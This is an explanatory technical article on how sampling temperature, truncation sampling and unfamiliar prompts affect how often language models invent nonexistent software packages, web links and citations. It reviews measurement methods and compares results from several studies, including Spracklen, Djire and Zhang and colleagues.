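# Invented packages, links and citations: how low sampling temperature and unfamiliar prompts affect language models

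## What is an invented package, link or citation, and how is the rate measured?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, often refer to external resources: software packages, web addresses, code repositories and publications. Anyone can check whether such a resource exists. If it does not, it is an invented resource, which the research literature usually calls a "hallucinated" one. Invented names tend to look right. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, note that code with an invented package is usually syntactically valid, so the fault is discovered only when someone tries to install the package or run the code.

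Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, ran 16 code-writing models on Python and JavaScript tasks and collected 576,000 code samples. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, and at least 21.7% of those named by open-source models. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures are out of date. Models also invent citations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court sanctioned a New York attorney whose brief contained case citations that ChatGPT had made up, as Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) recount in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*.

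A language model might plausibly invent packages, links and citations more often under two conditions. One is a low sampling temperature, a setting that keeps the model closer to its most likely words. The other is an unfamiliar prompt, a request about something the training data covered thinly or not at all. Testing either claim requires knowing how a model produces a name, how researchers establish that the name doesn't refer to anything real, and what they divide by to compute a rate.

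### Three examples

Suppose a user asks for help with river-level data. The model writes Python code that starts with `import rivergauge_tools`, but the registry has no entry under that name. A registry is the public list from which a language's packages are installed, such as PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript, RubyGems for Ruby and crates.io for Rust.

The model then sends the user to `flows.hydrodata.example/v2/daily-levels` for the data. (Internet standards reserve the ending `.example` for illustrations, so nobody can own this address.) The domain is `hydrodata.example`, the subdomain is `flows`, and everything after the first slash is the path. The model can invent any of these parts. If it invents the domain, that domain may have no owner. If it invents the subdomain, the domain has an owner who never set up that subdomain. If it invents the path, the website exists but has no such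 page.

For background reading, the model recommends K. Lindqvist and R. Osei, "Winter Flow in Ice-Covered Rivers", *Journal of Northern Hydrology*, 2019, an article that does not exist. Real cases are often harder to classify because a reference can mix true and false parts, such as a real title with the wrong authors, or a real journal with a DOI (the permanent identifier of a publication) that leads nowhere. Researchers have to decide how many parts must be wrong before a reference counts as invented rather than careless. Package names don't have this problem, since a name is either on the list of existing packages or not.

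Invented names are a security problem because an outsider can register an unregistered package name or domain and then receive its installations or visits. Spracklen and colleagues point out that the danger grows when a model repeats an invented name, because many users then get the same one.

### From scores to names

A model writes text one token at a time, a token being a short word or a fragment of a longer one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around the model turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token and appends it to the text. The name `rivergauge_tools` might consist of the tokens `river`, `gauge`, `_` and `tools`, which are all ordinary tokens that could reasonably follow one another. None of these steps checks the name against a package registry. According to Djire and colleagues, the choice of a package comes from the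 model's memory and not from verified package data. A model that has no tool for looking things up therefore produces real and invented names in the same way.

Temperature enters where scores become probabilities. If token *i* has the score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens *j* in the vocabulary and T is the temperature. This formula is the softmax function, with every score divided by T beforehand. A toy vocabulary of three tokens shows the effect:

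| Score of the token | Probability at T = 2 | at T = 1 | at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6% | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| 1 | 30.7% | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| 0 | 18.6% | 9.0% | 1.6% |

Lowering the temperature T moves probability towards the most likely token. It never changes which token is most likely, because dividing all scores by the same positive number keeps them in the same order.

As T approaches 0, the probability of the top token approaches 1. At exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software instead takes the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding. This removes chance from the choice of tokens. Djire and colleagues ran every experiment three times, and the standard deviation of the Python invention rate across runs was 0.00 points under greedy decoding and 0.67 points under ordinary sampling.

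Truncation sampling restrains the choice differently, by discarding unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's probability. In the column for T = 1 above, top-k with k = 2, top-p with p = 0.9 and min-p with a fraction of 0.2 all happen to discard the third token. The software then rescales the other two to 73.1% and 26.9%.

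Temperature and truncation are usually applied together, so both matter when interpreting an experiment. For ordinary sampling, their reference setting, Djire and colleagues used T = 1.0 and top-k with k = 50, and disabled top-p by setting it to 1.0. This setting already excluded very unlikely tokens, so comparing greedy decoding with unrestricted sampling might give different results.

### Where users can still set the temperature

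Many current commercial models no longer offer the choice. Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026), in *PerfArena*, a ranking of models by the speed and energy use of the code they write, wanted all 13 of their models to run at temperature 0. Only two did: xAI's Grok 4.6 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash. Citing the providers' documentation, Rua and colleagues give the reasons for the rest:

| Provider and models | What happens to a requested temperature of 0 |
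|---|---|
| OpenAI, five models including GPT-6 Astra | The interface accepts only the default for reasoning models |
| Anthropic, four models including Claude Opus 5.5 | The interface accepts only the default for reasoning models |
| Google, Gemini 3.8 Flash | The interface ignores the setting |
| DeepSeek, V4.1 Flash | The interface ignores the setting in the default thinking mode |
| xAI, Grok 4.6 | The model runs at 0 |
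| Zhipu, GLM-5.3-Flash | The model runs at 0 |

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Users of most of the models in this table cannot, in practice, lower the temperature. People who run open-weight models on their own machines still can, because they control every sampling setting, as can users of the minority of commercial interfaces that still let them set it.

An ignored temperature setting is more likely to mislead researchers than a refused one. Gemini 3.8 Flash ignores the setting, so an experiment that compares temperature 0 with temperature 1 on that model is comparing the default with itself. Any difference is noise, and the likely finding of "no effect" is not evidence about temperature.

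### What makes a prompt unfamiliar

Researchers call a prompt out-of-distribution when it differs from what the model learned in training. Such a prompt may be about a package, link or publication that is too recent or too rare for the model to have learned about, or that does not exist.

A prompt can be unfamiliar because it concerns a library released after the model's training data ends. To test the effect of recency, Spracklen and colleagues chose 240 subject tags on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and took the most upvoted questions from 2023 and, separately, from all earlier years. That gave 9,600 prompts for each of the two languages, half of them recent. But a question's date is only a rough measure of how unfamiliar it is to a model. A question from 2023 may concern a library that was already ten years old, and any model with a later training cutoff may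 have seen the question and its answers.

A subject can also predate the cutoff and still be rare, like a package with a few dozen users or a paper that hardly anyone cites. Outsiders can seldom count how often something occurs in a model's training data, so they have to use popularity as a proxy. The package studies draw heavily on popular packages. Djire and colleagues derived their 4,000 prompts from the 1,000 most popular packages in each of four languages, and Spracklen and colleagues built the second half of their test from the 5,000 most downloaded packages in each of two. Both sets of prompts describe common tasks, so the reported rates probably understate how often models invent packages for obscure ones.

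The prompt may also name something that does not exist. Djire and colleagues tested this by planting fabricated package names in prompts. Such a test measures something slightly different from a gap in the model's memory, because the user supplies the false name and the model can fail just by treating it as real.

### Checking packages, and the standard-library error

Researchers check whether a package exists by looking up its name in a copy of the registry. Djire and colleagues collected every package name on PyPI, npm, RubyGems and crates.io as of March 4, 2026. A fixed copy lets others repeat the count, but the result depends on the day the copy was made. If someone registered a name that a model had invented before that day, the check counts it as real. For this reason, Spracklen and colleagues warn that a package's presence in a registry does not establish that it is trustworthy. The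 check also wrongly counts a package as invented if it existed when the model was trained but the registry has since removed it.

In Python, a package's name in an import line can differ from its name in the registry. For example, users install `PyYAML` but write `import yaml`. A check that reads import lines has to translate import names into registry names.

The best-documented mistake is counting standard-library modules as inventions. Modules such as `os`, `math` and `json` come with Python, so they need no installation and have no entry on PyPI, and a check against PyPI alone counts them as invented. Djire and colleagues say that earlier evaluations made this error, and they measured its size by scoring the same output with and without a list of standard-library modules. Averaged over eight small open-weight models, the Python rate under ordinary sampling was 32.3% without the list and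 24.7% with it, so nearly a quarter of the apparent inventions were real modules.

The largest error was 9.4 points, a drop from 28.4% to 19.0%. It occurred with Self-Refine, a method in which the model criticises and rewrites its own answer. In Ruby, the error never exceeded 2.5 points.

Because the error varies between methods, it can also distort comparisons. In Python, greedy decoding looked one point better than Self-Refine before the correction, but Self-Refine was 0.3 points better after it, a difference well within the variation between runs. The error has little effect on the temperature comparison because it was similar under ordinary sampling (7.6 points) and greedy decoding (8.1 points). An uncorrected Python study would therefore get the rates badly wrong but the difference between the two settings roughly right.

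### Telling a dead link from one that never existed

Opening a web address involves two checks. First, the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, translates the domain and subdomain into a server's network address. If DNS has no record of them, the connection fails. Otherwise, the server returns a status code under HTTP, the web's protocol. A code of 200 means the page is there, 404 means the server has no such page, and 403 means the server refuses the request. An invented domain or subdomain usually fails at the DNS lookup, while an invented path usually fails at the server.

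Real pages often disappear, so a link that fails may not be invented. To tell invented links from links to pages that once existed, Rao and colleagues looked up each failing link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive that has saved copies of web pages for decades. They call a link stale if the archive holds a copy from any date, and hallucinated if it holds none.

The distinction changes how systems compare. In their data, 10.1% of the links from OpenAI's deep research agent, which writes long reports after many searches, failed to open, as did 8.8% of the links from GPT-4o's search version. The archive had copies of most of the agent's dead pages, leaving 3.5% of its links as probable inventions. It had no copies of GPT-4o's failed links, so the full 8.8% counted as probable inventions, though that sample had only 387 links (95% interval 6.2% to 11.6%). An earlier study, *How well do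 LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), checked invalid links from five models against the same archive and found copies of between 0% and 6.5% of them, so nearly all had probably never worked.

Blocked requests are one source of error. Many sites turn away automated visitors, and academic publishers do so often. In one of Rao and colleagues' two data sets, between 6.6% and 17.0% of links, depending on the model, returned a 403 error, which means the site refused the request. They did not count these as failures, and when they opened such pages in a real browser, 99.7% were live. Reddit also limits automated checks, so they counted all Reddit links as working after checking some by hand. Reddit supplied 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links, so counting them all as failures would have more than tripled that model's share of failing links, from 8.5% to 26.7%.

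The archive also has gaps, which inflate the count of invented links because a real page that the archive missed is counted as invented once it goes offline. Rao and colleagues concede this in a footnote, yet they describe their counts as lower bounds, partly on the ground that incomplete archiving can make an invented link look stale. That reasoning seems backwards, because a page that never existed cannot have an archived copy, except in the rare case where a site returns a page for every address and the archive saves it.

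*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied Rao and colleagues' classification to chatbots with web search, and its results hint at this inflation. Only 1–2% of the cited links counted as hallucinated, and some of those had come from the search results. Because a search engine has normally visited the pages it lists, these links most likely pointed to real pages that disappeared without leaving an archived copy.

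Automated checks can't classify every link. When Rao and colleagues gave three models their link-checking tool, urlhealth, 10% to 20% of the links ended up as "unknown" because of timeouts, paywalls and blocking. A browser check of 600 of these links found that 89% were live, or blocked but accessible.

The checker has to search bibliographic databases for a publication's title, authors and identifier, and judge near-matches, because publications have no registry snapshot or status code. Rao and colleagues report that CiteAudit, a 2026 benchmark for this task, reached 97% accuracy on generated test cases and 90% on real ones. If one verdict in ten is wrong, a measured invention rate of a few percent could be due entirely to checking errors.

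### One set of answers, four rates

The invention rate is the share of named resources that do not exist. That sounds like a single number, but it depends on what one counts. Take four prompts to a coding model, with A, B, C and D standing for invented packages:

- The answer to prompt 1 names NumPy, pandas, SciPy, Matplotlib, A, B, C and D.
- The answer to prompt 2 names NumPy and A.
- The answer to prompt 3 names NumPy and pandas.
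- The answer to prompt 4 names no package.

| What one counts | Calculation | Invention rate |
|---|---|---|
| All mentions | 5 of 12 | 41.7% |
| Unique names | 4 of 8 | 50.0% |
| Average per prompt, an empty answer counting as 0 | (50% + 50% + 0% + 0%) / 4 | 25.0% |
| Average over answers that name something | (50% + 50% + 0%) / 3 | 33.3% |

All four rows use the same answers and all four rates are valid, but the highest is twice the lowest. The share of all mentions is the probability that a randomly chosen package name is invented, and answers that list many packages weigh most heavily in it. The average per prompt is closer to what a typical user encounters. The count of unique names shows how many different invented names someone could register, and Spracklen and colleagues counted 205,474.

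Djire and colleagues report both the share of all mentions, which they call the micro rate, and the average per prompt, the macro rate:

micro rate = N_invented / N_named

macro rate = (1 / number of prompts) × Σ_i (n_invented,i / n_named,i)

N is the number of names in all answers, and n_i is the number of names in the answer to prompt *i*. An answer with no names adds 0 to the sum.

The two rates can differ widely. For Qwen-1.5b, a small model from Alibaba, the rate on Rust prompts was 63.1% of all mentions and 39.8% per prompt. This model often produced long lists, which had the highest rates of invented packages. For DeepSeek-1.3b on Ruby prompts, the rate was 40.8% of all mentions and 17.6% per prompt. That model named only about one package per prompt, so part of the gap may come from empty answers, which were each scored as zero.

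Scoring empty answers as zero can mislead comparisons between settings, because a setting that makes a model name fewer packages can lower the macro rate without making any name more reliable. Djire and colleagues therefore added a separate usefulness score, which gives no credit for an empty answer.

Rao and colleagues count unique addresses, so an invented link that appears twenty times counts the same as one that appears once. Their percentages and the package percentages of Djire and colleagues have different denominators, so a 5% rate for links and a 25% rate for packages would not show that models invent packages five times as often as links.

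## What does lowering the temperature do to the chance of an invented name?

The argument that low temperature makes models invent more is that it keeps a model closer to its most likely answer, so if that answer is wrong, the model gives it more often. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) make this argument in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, a survey of why models produce false statements. They write that a temperature below 1 reduces diversity while "increasing the risk of confidently producing incorrect facts", and conclude that it makes hallucinations worse.

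They blame greedy decoding and beam search for the same reason. Beam search extends several candidate texts at once and keeps those with the highest total probability. In their example, a model writing a biography picks a likely but wrong occupation, "doctor" instead of "lawyer", and then builds the rest of the life story on it.

### The source behind the claim

Lamba and colleagues cite only *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* by Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) for the sentence about temperature. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, continue the openings of web documents for up to 200 tokens. They measured how predictable, varied and repetitive the passages were and asked people how typical the text seemed, but they did not measure factual accuracy.

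Their main finding about greedy decoding was that 73.7% of the passages ended in a loop of the same phrase, compared with 0.7% at T = 0.9 and 0.2% under unrestricted sampling at T = 1. Looping makes a passage useless, but it doesn't by itself add false claims.

If anything, the study by Holtzman and colleagues gives a reason to expect fewer invented names at low temperature. They trace the incoherence of unrestricted sampling to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together receive too much probability. Lowering the temperature reduces that total probability. The one made-up word they point out, "umidauda", apparently a bird, came from unrestricted sampling.

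The survey also cites *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* by Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), a study of machine translation, for its broader claim about decoding. Stahlberg and Byrne built a search that always finds the translation with the highest score. Ordinary beam search missed that translation for more than half of the sentences, and this often gave a better result because the highest-scoring translation was frequently empty. The study shows that a model's most probable output can be plainly wrong, though it isn't evidence about invented facts either.

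The survey's claim therefore rests on reasoning, which holds only under a condition that Lamba and colleagues give a few lines later. They write that decoding can amplify a learned association when that association is biased, weakly grounded or incorrect. When the strongest association is correct, lowering the temperature suppresses errors instead.

### A whole name as a single choice

The simplest way to see both effects is to pretend that a model chooses a whole name in one step. Dividing a score by T before the exponential is the same as raising the resulting probability to the power 1/T, so a name with probability p at T = 1 has, at temperature T, the probability

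p_T(name) = p(name)^(1/T) / Σ p(other name)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all possible answers, including the name itself. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so one squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.25 the power is 4. As T approaches 0, the likeliest answer takes everything.

Consider four prompts, with these probabilities at T = 1:

- **Case A:** one real name has 0.6, and two inventions have 0.3 and 0.1.
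- **Case B:** one invention has 0.5, and two real names have 0.3 and 0.2.
- **Case C:** one real name has 0.2, and forty inventions have 0.02 each.
- **Case D:** one invention has 0.6, and the answer "I don't know" has 0.4.

In case A, squaring gives 0.36 for the real name and 0.09 and 0.01 for the inventions. The inventions then hold 0.10 out of 0.46, or 21.7%. The same calculation for all four cases gives the chance that the answer is an invention:

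| Case | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.25 | T near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a real name leads | 40.0% | 21.7% | 6.0% | 0% |
| B: an invention leads | 50.0% | 65.8% | 86.6% | 100% |
| C: a real name leads many weak inventions | 80.0% | 28.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| D: an invention leads "I don't know" | 60.0% | 69.2% | 83.5% | 100% |

Case C is the most striking, because the model gives the real name only 20% of the time at T = 1 but ends up always giving it. Even at T = 1, the real name is ten times as likely as any single invention, and squaring raises that ratio to 100. The inventions are the tail that Holtzman and colleagues describe, at the level of names. Case B is the situation that Lamba and colleagues have in mind, where the model can produce two suitable real names but a low temperature keeps it from giving either.

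In case D, the only resource the model names is invented, so the share of named resources that are invented is 100% at every temperature. The average per prompt, with an empty answer scored as 0, rises from 60% to 100% as the temperature falls. Researchers could therefore report no effect of temperature or a large one from the same answers, depending on which measure they used.

A low temperature also makes the model look more certain than it is. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) notes that the entropy of the next token, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, goes to zero as T does if one token has the highest score. In case B, the chance of the invented name rises from 50% to 100%, although the model's knowledge has not changed. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), on industrial uses of language models, similarly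 does not treat temperature as a remedy, because a lower setting reduces the variation between runs but cannot prevent errors that come from missing, outdated or incorrect associations.

The likeliest answer settles what happens as T approaches 0. It doesn't settle every step on the way there. For the steps, compare the inventions as a group with all other answers:

odds of an invention = Σ_inventions p^(1/T) / Σ_others p^(1/T)

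A small cut in temperature raises the chance of an invention if the average of ln p is higher over the inventions than over the other answers, and lowers it if the average is lower. Each average weights an answer by its current probability within its group. The first average minus the second is the rate at which the log odds of an invention change with 1/T.

Lowering the temperature can first reduce the chance of an invented name and then increase it. Suppose that at T = 1 one invented name has a probability of 0.30, thirty others have 0.01 each, and two real names have 0.25 and 0.15. The total chance of an invented name is then 60.0%. It falls to 52.2% at T = 0.5, because the thirty unlikely inventions lose most of their probability. It rises to 64.7% at T = 0.25, as the most likely invention gains probability at the expense of the real names, and approaches 100% as T approaches 0.

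### The mix of prompts

Researchers report averages over many prompts, which can hide that lowering the temperature raises the invention rate for some prompts and reduces it for others. If half of the prompts are like case B and half like case C, the average invention rate is 65.0% at T = 1, 47.2% at T = 0.5 and 50.0% as T approaches 0. It is lowest, at about 41%, near T = 0.35.

With such a mix, whether an experimenter finds that lowering the temperature helps or hurts depends on which temperatures they compare. Greedy decoding does 15 points better than T = 1 but 9 points worse than T = 0.35.

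The proportions of these cases matter just as much. If a share w of the prompts is like case B and the rest are like case C, the rate of invented names is 80% − 30% × w at T = 1 and 100% × w under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding has the lower rate when w is below 8/13 (about 62%) and the higher rate when w is above it. Two sound studies of the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they used different prompts. Prompts built from popular packages, such as those used by Spracklen and colleagues and by Djire and colleagues, probably include many cases like A, in which the model's most probable name is real. A set of obscure prompts might include far more cases like B.

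One large experiment outside packages and links fits this picture. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) gave 35 open-weight models long synthetic documents and questions to answer. Some questions were about people and things that appear nowhere in the documents, or about details that a particular document lacks. Any specific answer to these is a fabrication, and the right answer is that the information is missing, as in case D. Roig ran every model at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, eight times each.

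Across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, T = 0 produced the fewest fabrications in 42, and one of three higher temperatures did in the other 48. Roig concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for the majority of models, but this count compares T = 0 with the best of the three higher temperatures. If temperature made no difference, T = 0 should come first in about a quarter of the combinations. It came first in 47%, while the higher temperatures came first in an average of 18% each. The best temperature seems to vary from model to model, and the count gives no reason to avoid T = 0 in general.

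The differences are also close to the noise. Two servers with identical hardware, running the same model at T = 0, had fabrication rates of 24.0% and 21.6%. Low temperature did help in some cases. DeepSeek V3.1, an open-weight model from 2025, had a fabrication rate of 7.7% at T = 0 and 9.8% at T = 1.0 with documents of 128,000 tokens. A clearer drawback of T = 0 was repetition. On long documents, some models kept generating text without stopping far more often at T = 0 than at T = 1.0, in the worst case 48 times as often.

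*Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (2025) is a benchmark that separates "defective" hallucinations from "intelligent" ones with creative value. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.4 reduced the defective kind in every model tested, but the effect was very small. The largest drop was GPT-4o mini's, from 5.0% to 4.5%.

### Temperature acts on tokens, not on names

A real model applies the temperature to each token in turn, not to the whole name at once, and this can completely change the outcome.

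Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, but it can miss the most likely name. Suppose five invented names begin with the token `river` and have a probability of 0.11 each, while one real name begins with `hydro` and has a probability of 0.45. The real name is about four times as likely as any one of the invented names. But `river` as a first token has a probability of 5 × 0.11 = 0.55, so greedy decoding picks it and can then only produce an invented name.

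| Chance of an invention | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.25 | T near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature applied to whole names | 55.0% | 23.0% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Temperature applied to each token | 55.0% | 59.9% | 69.1% | 100% |

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that the two procedures differ in general, and call the belief that they are equivalent a common misconception. For names, the weight that each procedure gives to a first token is

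whole names: Σ p(name)^(1/T)

token by token: (Σ p(name))^(1/T)

where both sums run over the names that begin with that token. At T = 0.5, `river` has a weight of 5 × 0.11² = 0.0605 by the first formula and 0.55² = 0.3025 by the second. `hydro` has 0.45² = 0.2025 by both, so it wins under the first and loses under the second. Karan and Du conclude that low-temperature sampling favours tokens with several weak continuations, whereas sharpening whole texts favours tokens with a few strong ones.

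Rescaling causes the difference. After `river`, each of the five continuations has a probability of 0.2. Squaring makes each of them 0.04, and the software then rescales them to add up to 1, which puts them back at 0.2. This removes the penalty for being individually unlikely, so each invented name ends up with five times the weight, relative to the real name, that it would have had in a single choice. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the two procedures agree only if the rescaling factors along a text multiply to the same number for every possible text, which is almost never true of a language model.

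Swapping the labels gives the opposite result. If the five names that begin with `river` are real and the one that begins with `hydro` is invented, greedy decoding produces a real name even though the most likely whole name is invented. This arrangement is plausible because families of real packages often share a prefix. Choosing token by token makes the outcome harder to predict from the probabilities of whole names, but it doesn't by itself favour invented names.

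Other procedures can find the more likely name. In the first version of the example, a beam search that keeps two candidates would keep both `river` and `hydro`, then return the real name because no continuation of `river` exceeds 0.11. Karan and Du built a sampler that approximates the sharpening of whole texts. It repeatedly rewrites the text from a random point onwards and accepts or rejects the new version, partly based on the probability the model assigns to it. They tested it on mathematics, programming, science questions and general instructions, but did not check whether the names in the answers existed. Neither procedure would help in case B, where the most likely whole name is invented.

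Because the model chooses one token at a time, long names are also more likely to contain an error at high temperature. Suppose a real web address takes 15 tokens, and at each one the model gives 0.97 to the correct token and 0.03 to a wrong token that leads to a nonexistent address. At T = 1, the probability of a correct address is 0.97^15, or 63.3%, so the model invents an address in 36.7% of its answers. At T = 0.5, the probability of each correct token rises to 0.97² / (0.97² + 0.03²), or 99.9%, and the chance of an invention drops to 1.4%. Greedy decoding always produces the correct address. For a package name of four tokens with the same probabilities, the chance of an invention is 11.5% at T = 1 and 0.4% at T = 0.5. Other things being equal, lowering the temperature should therefore help links and citations more than package names.

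If the address instead has one token at which the wrong continuation has probability 0.6 and the correct one 0.4, the chance of an invention is 73.9% at T = 1 and 69.6% at T = 0.5. The chance falls because the other 14 tokens are more likely to be correct at the lower temperature. Under greedy decoding it is 100%, because the model always picks the wrong continuation at that one token.

### Early commitment

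A model that writes token by token normally cannot delete what it has written, so an early mistake affects everything after it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied this in ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4, both now long out of date. They define a snowballed hallucination as a false statement that the model makes to justify an earlier error but can identify as false when asked about it separately.

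Zhang and colleagues wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions, 500 of each of three kinds, that they expected a model to need several steps to answer. The first kind asked whether a number was prime, and every number was. The second asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given university, and none had. The third listed 12 flights and asked whether they connected two cities, and they never did. The models nevertheless usually answered immediately, with "Yes" or "No" as the first token in 98.4% of ChatGPT's answers and 95.7% of GPT-4's.

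Under greedy decoding, ChatGPT was wrong on 60.1% of the questions and GPT-4 on 83.4%. After answering wrongly, the models invented support, such as a factorisation of a prime number or a flight that was not on the list. In a fresh session, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false justifications as wrong and GPT-4 recognised 87%, so missing knowledge can't explain those errors.

Zhang and colleagues then raised the temperature, and the share of wrong answers hardly moved:

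| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.6 | T = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 60.1% | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4 | 83.4% | 82.5% | 81.7% |

Some of the published percentages do not match the published counts, but recalculating from the counts changes these averages by less than one percentage point. The direction of the change also depended on the kind of question. Between T = 0 and T = 0.9, ChatGPT's errors fell from 339 to 312 on prime numbers and rose from 153 to 163 on senators.

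The average may be flat because one candidate for the first token is usually much more probable than the others. For example, if the model gives the wrong first token a probability of 0.9 at T = 1 on 60% of the questions and 0.1 on the other 40%, the overall error rate is 60.0% under greedy decoding, 59.5% at T = 0.6 and 58.4% at T = 0.9. Zhang and colleagues could not check this explanation because they had no access to the models' probabilities.

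These results bear on the survey's second argument. In a summary table, Lamba and colleagues link snowballing to greedy decoding, beam search and low temperature, again citing Holtzman and colleagues, who did not study snowballing. Snowballing needs only a wrong early token that stays in the text. The model can pick such a token by chance at a high temperature, or because it was the most probable one at a low temperature.

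Zhang and colleagues argue that truncation sampling doesn't help, because top-k and top-p only narrow the choice of tokens and so can only make the model more likely to commit to an answer immediately. They thought beam search might help, since a candidate that begins with the right answer could later score higher than the others, but OpenAI's interface did not support it.

Having the model reason before committing to an answer had a much larger effect than changing the temperature. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, the error rate fell to 9.4% for ChatGPT and 3.9% for GPT-4. Current reasoning models write such steps without being asked, so the original error rates are a poor guide to how often they make these errors. The steps can still go wrong in the same way, and about 95% of GPT-4's few remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed error.

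Later work on reasoning also found that a few tokens can decide an answer. According to *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026), *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a search for "pivotal tokens", which substantially change the probability that the final answer will be correct. In 2025, Lin and colleagues separately identified "critical tokens" in incorrect mathematical solutions and found that changing them could make the final answers substantially more accurate.

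In code, an import line could have the same effect as an early "Yes" or "No". Zhang and colleagues did not test code, but a model that has written `import rivergauge_tools` is likely to then call nonexistent functions from that invented package.

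## Do code models invent more packages at low temperature?

Most code models do not invent more packages at low temperature, though at least one small model seems to. Three studies compared how often models invent package names at different temperatures, and their results appear to conflict. Spracklen and colleagues found that the invention rate rises with temperature. Djire and colleagues found that greedy decoding lowers the rate on average but raises it for some models. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, found no significant effect in Rust, where packages are called crates.

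| | Spracklen and colleagues | Djire and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in the temperature test | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama 7B, DeepSeek 6.7B | Eight open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters | Four, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B |
| Languages | Python | Python, JavaScript, Ruby, Rust | Rust |
| Settings | Up to T = 2 (OpenAI) or T = 5 (the others) | Greedy decoding against T = 1 with top-k of 50 | T = 0 to 2, and up to 5 for Qwen |
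| Where the names came from | Mostly lists requested from the model | Lists requested from the model | References inside the generated code |

### A rise mainly above T = 1

Spracklen and colleagues tested temperature on a random sample of their Python prompts, so this test was much smaller than their main experiment. As they raised the temperature from each model's minimum to its maximum, the share of invented packages rose in all four models. For the two OpenAI models, it rose only slightly between 0 and 1, then steeply, reaching 8.9% for GPT-4 Turbo and 31.8% for GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 2. In the main experiment, the same two models had invented 3.6% and 5.8% of their Python packages. At the highest temperatures, the two open-source models produced more invented packages than real ones.

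Few people generate code at T = 2 or higher. Spracklen and colleagues say the default is usually between 0.7 and 1. Below that, low temperature had a small advantage in their test, and the best setting varied by model.

A detail in their appendix is more informative about low temperature than the test itself. In the main experiment, Spracklen and colleagues had the open-source models write code at T = 0.7, then asked them for the required packages at T = 0.01. At that setting, a token whose score is 0.1 higher than another's is about 22,000 times as likely (e^10), so the model nearly always takes its first choice. Almost all the package names came from these requests. Only 1,127 of CodeLlama 7B's 106,487 Python names came from install commands in the code.

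The average rate of 21.7% for open-source models is therefore close to the rate greedy decoding would give. Most of those invented packages were the model's most likely continuation, so lowering the temperature further could not have removed them.

### Truncation sampling made no useful difference

If invented packages came mainly from unlikely tokens, discarding those tokens should reduce them. Spracklen and colleagues tried top-p at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, top-k at 5, 10 and 15, and min-p at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They tested each setting separately, then tried one combination. OpenAI's interface offered only top-p, so they tested top-k and min-p only on DeepSeek and CodeLlama.

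The invention rate rose by 1.16% on average, which is small whether it means percentage points or a relative change (the paper does not specify). The paper concludes that greedy decoding would still produce invented packages, and notes that a model often repeats the same invented names when given the same prompt again.

The conclusion that unlikely tokens are not the main cause is probably right, but the truncation test may be poor evidence for it. Spracklen and colleagues do not state what temperature they used for the test. If they kept T = 0.01 for the package requests, the top token already had nearly all the probability, and truncation would have had almost no effect. The high invention rate at T = 0.01 is better evidence for the conclusion.

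This is consistent with the steep rise above T = 1, because a high temperature adds low-probability inventions to those that are already the model's first choice.

### Greedy decoding in eight small models

Djire and colleagues compared the two settings directly. They gave each model a coding task and asked for nothing but a list of useful packages. Averaged over all models and languages, the share of invented names was 29.7% under ordinary sampling and 25.6% under greedy decoding. The models differed enormously, as averages over the four languages show:

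| Model | Ordinary sampling | Greedy decoding | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 46.9% | 23.3% | −23.6 |
| Gemma 1B | 37.9% | 23.5% | −14.4 |
| Qwen 3B | 26.3% | 18.8% | −7.5 |
| Gemma 4B | 18.4% | 16.8% | −1.6 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 23.0% | 23.0% | 0 |
| Llama 8B | 30.6% | 30.6% | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 15.9% | 17.6% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 38.9% | 51.7% | +12.8 |

Greedy decoding had the lower rate in 16 of the 32 combinations of model and language, the higher rate in 7 and the same rate in 9. Some of the changes are small enough to be noise, but 14 of the decreases and 4 of the increases are at least twice the standard deviation between the three sampling runs.

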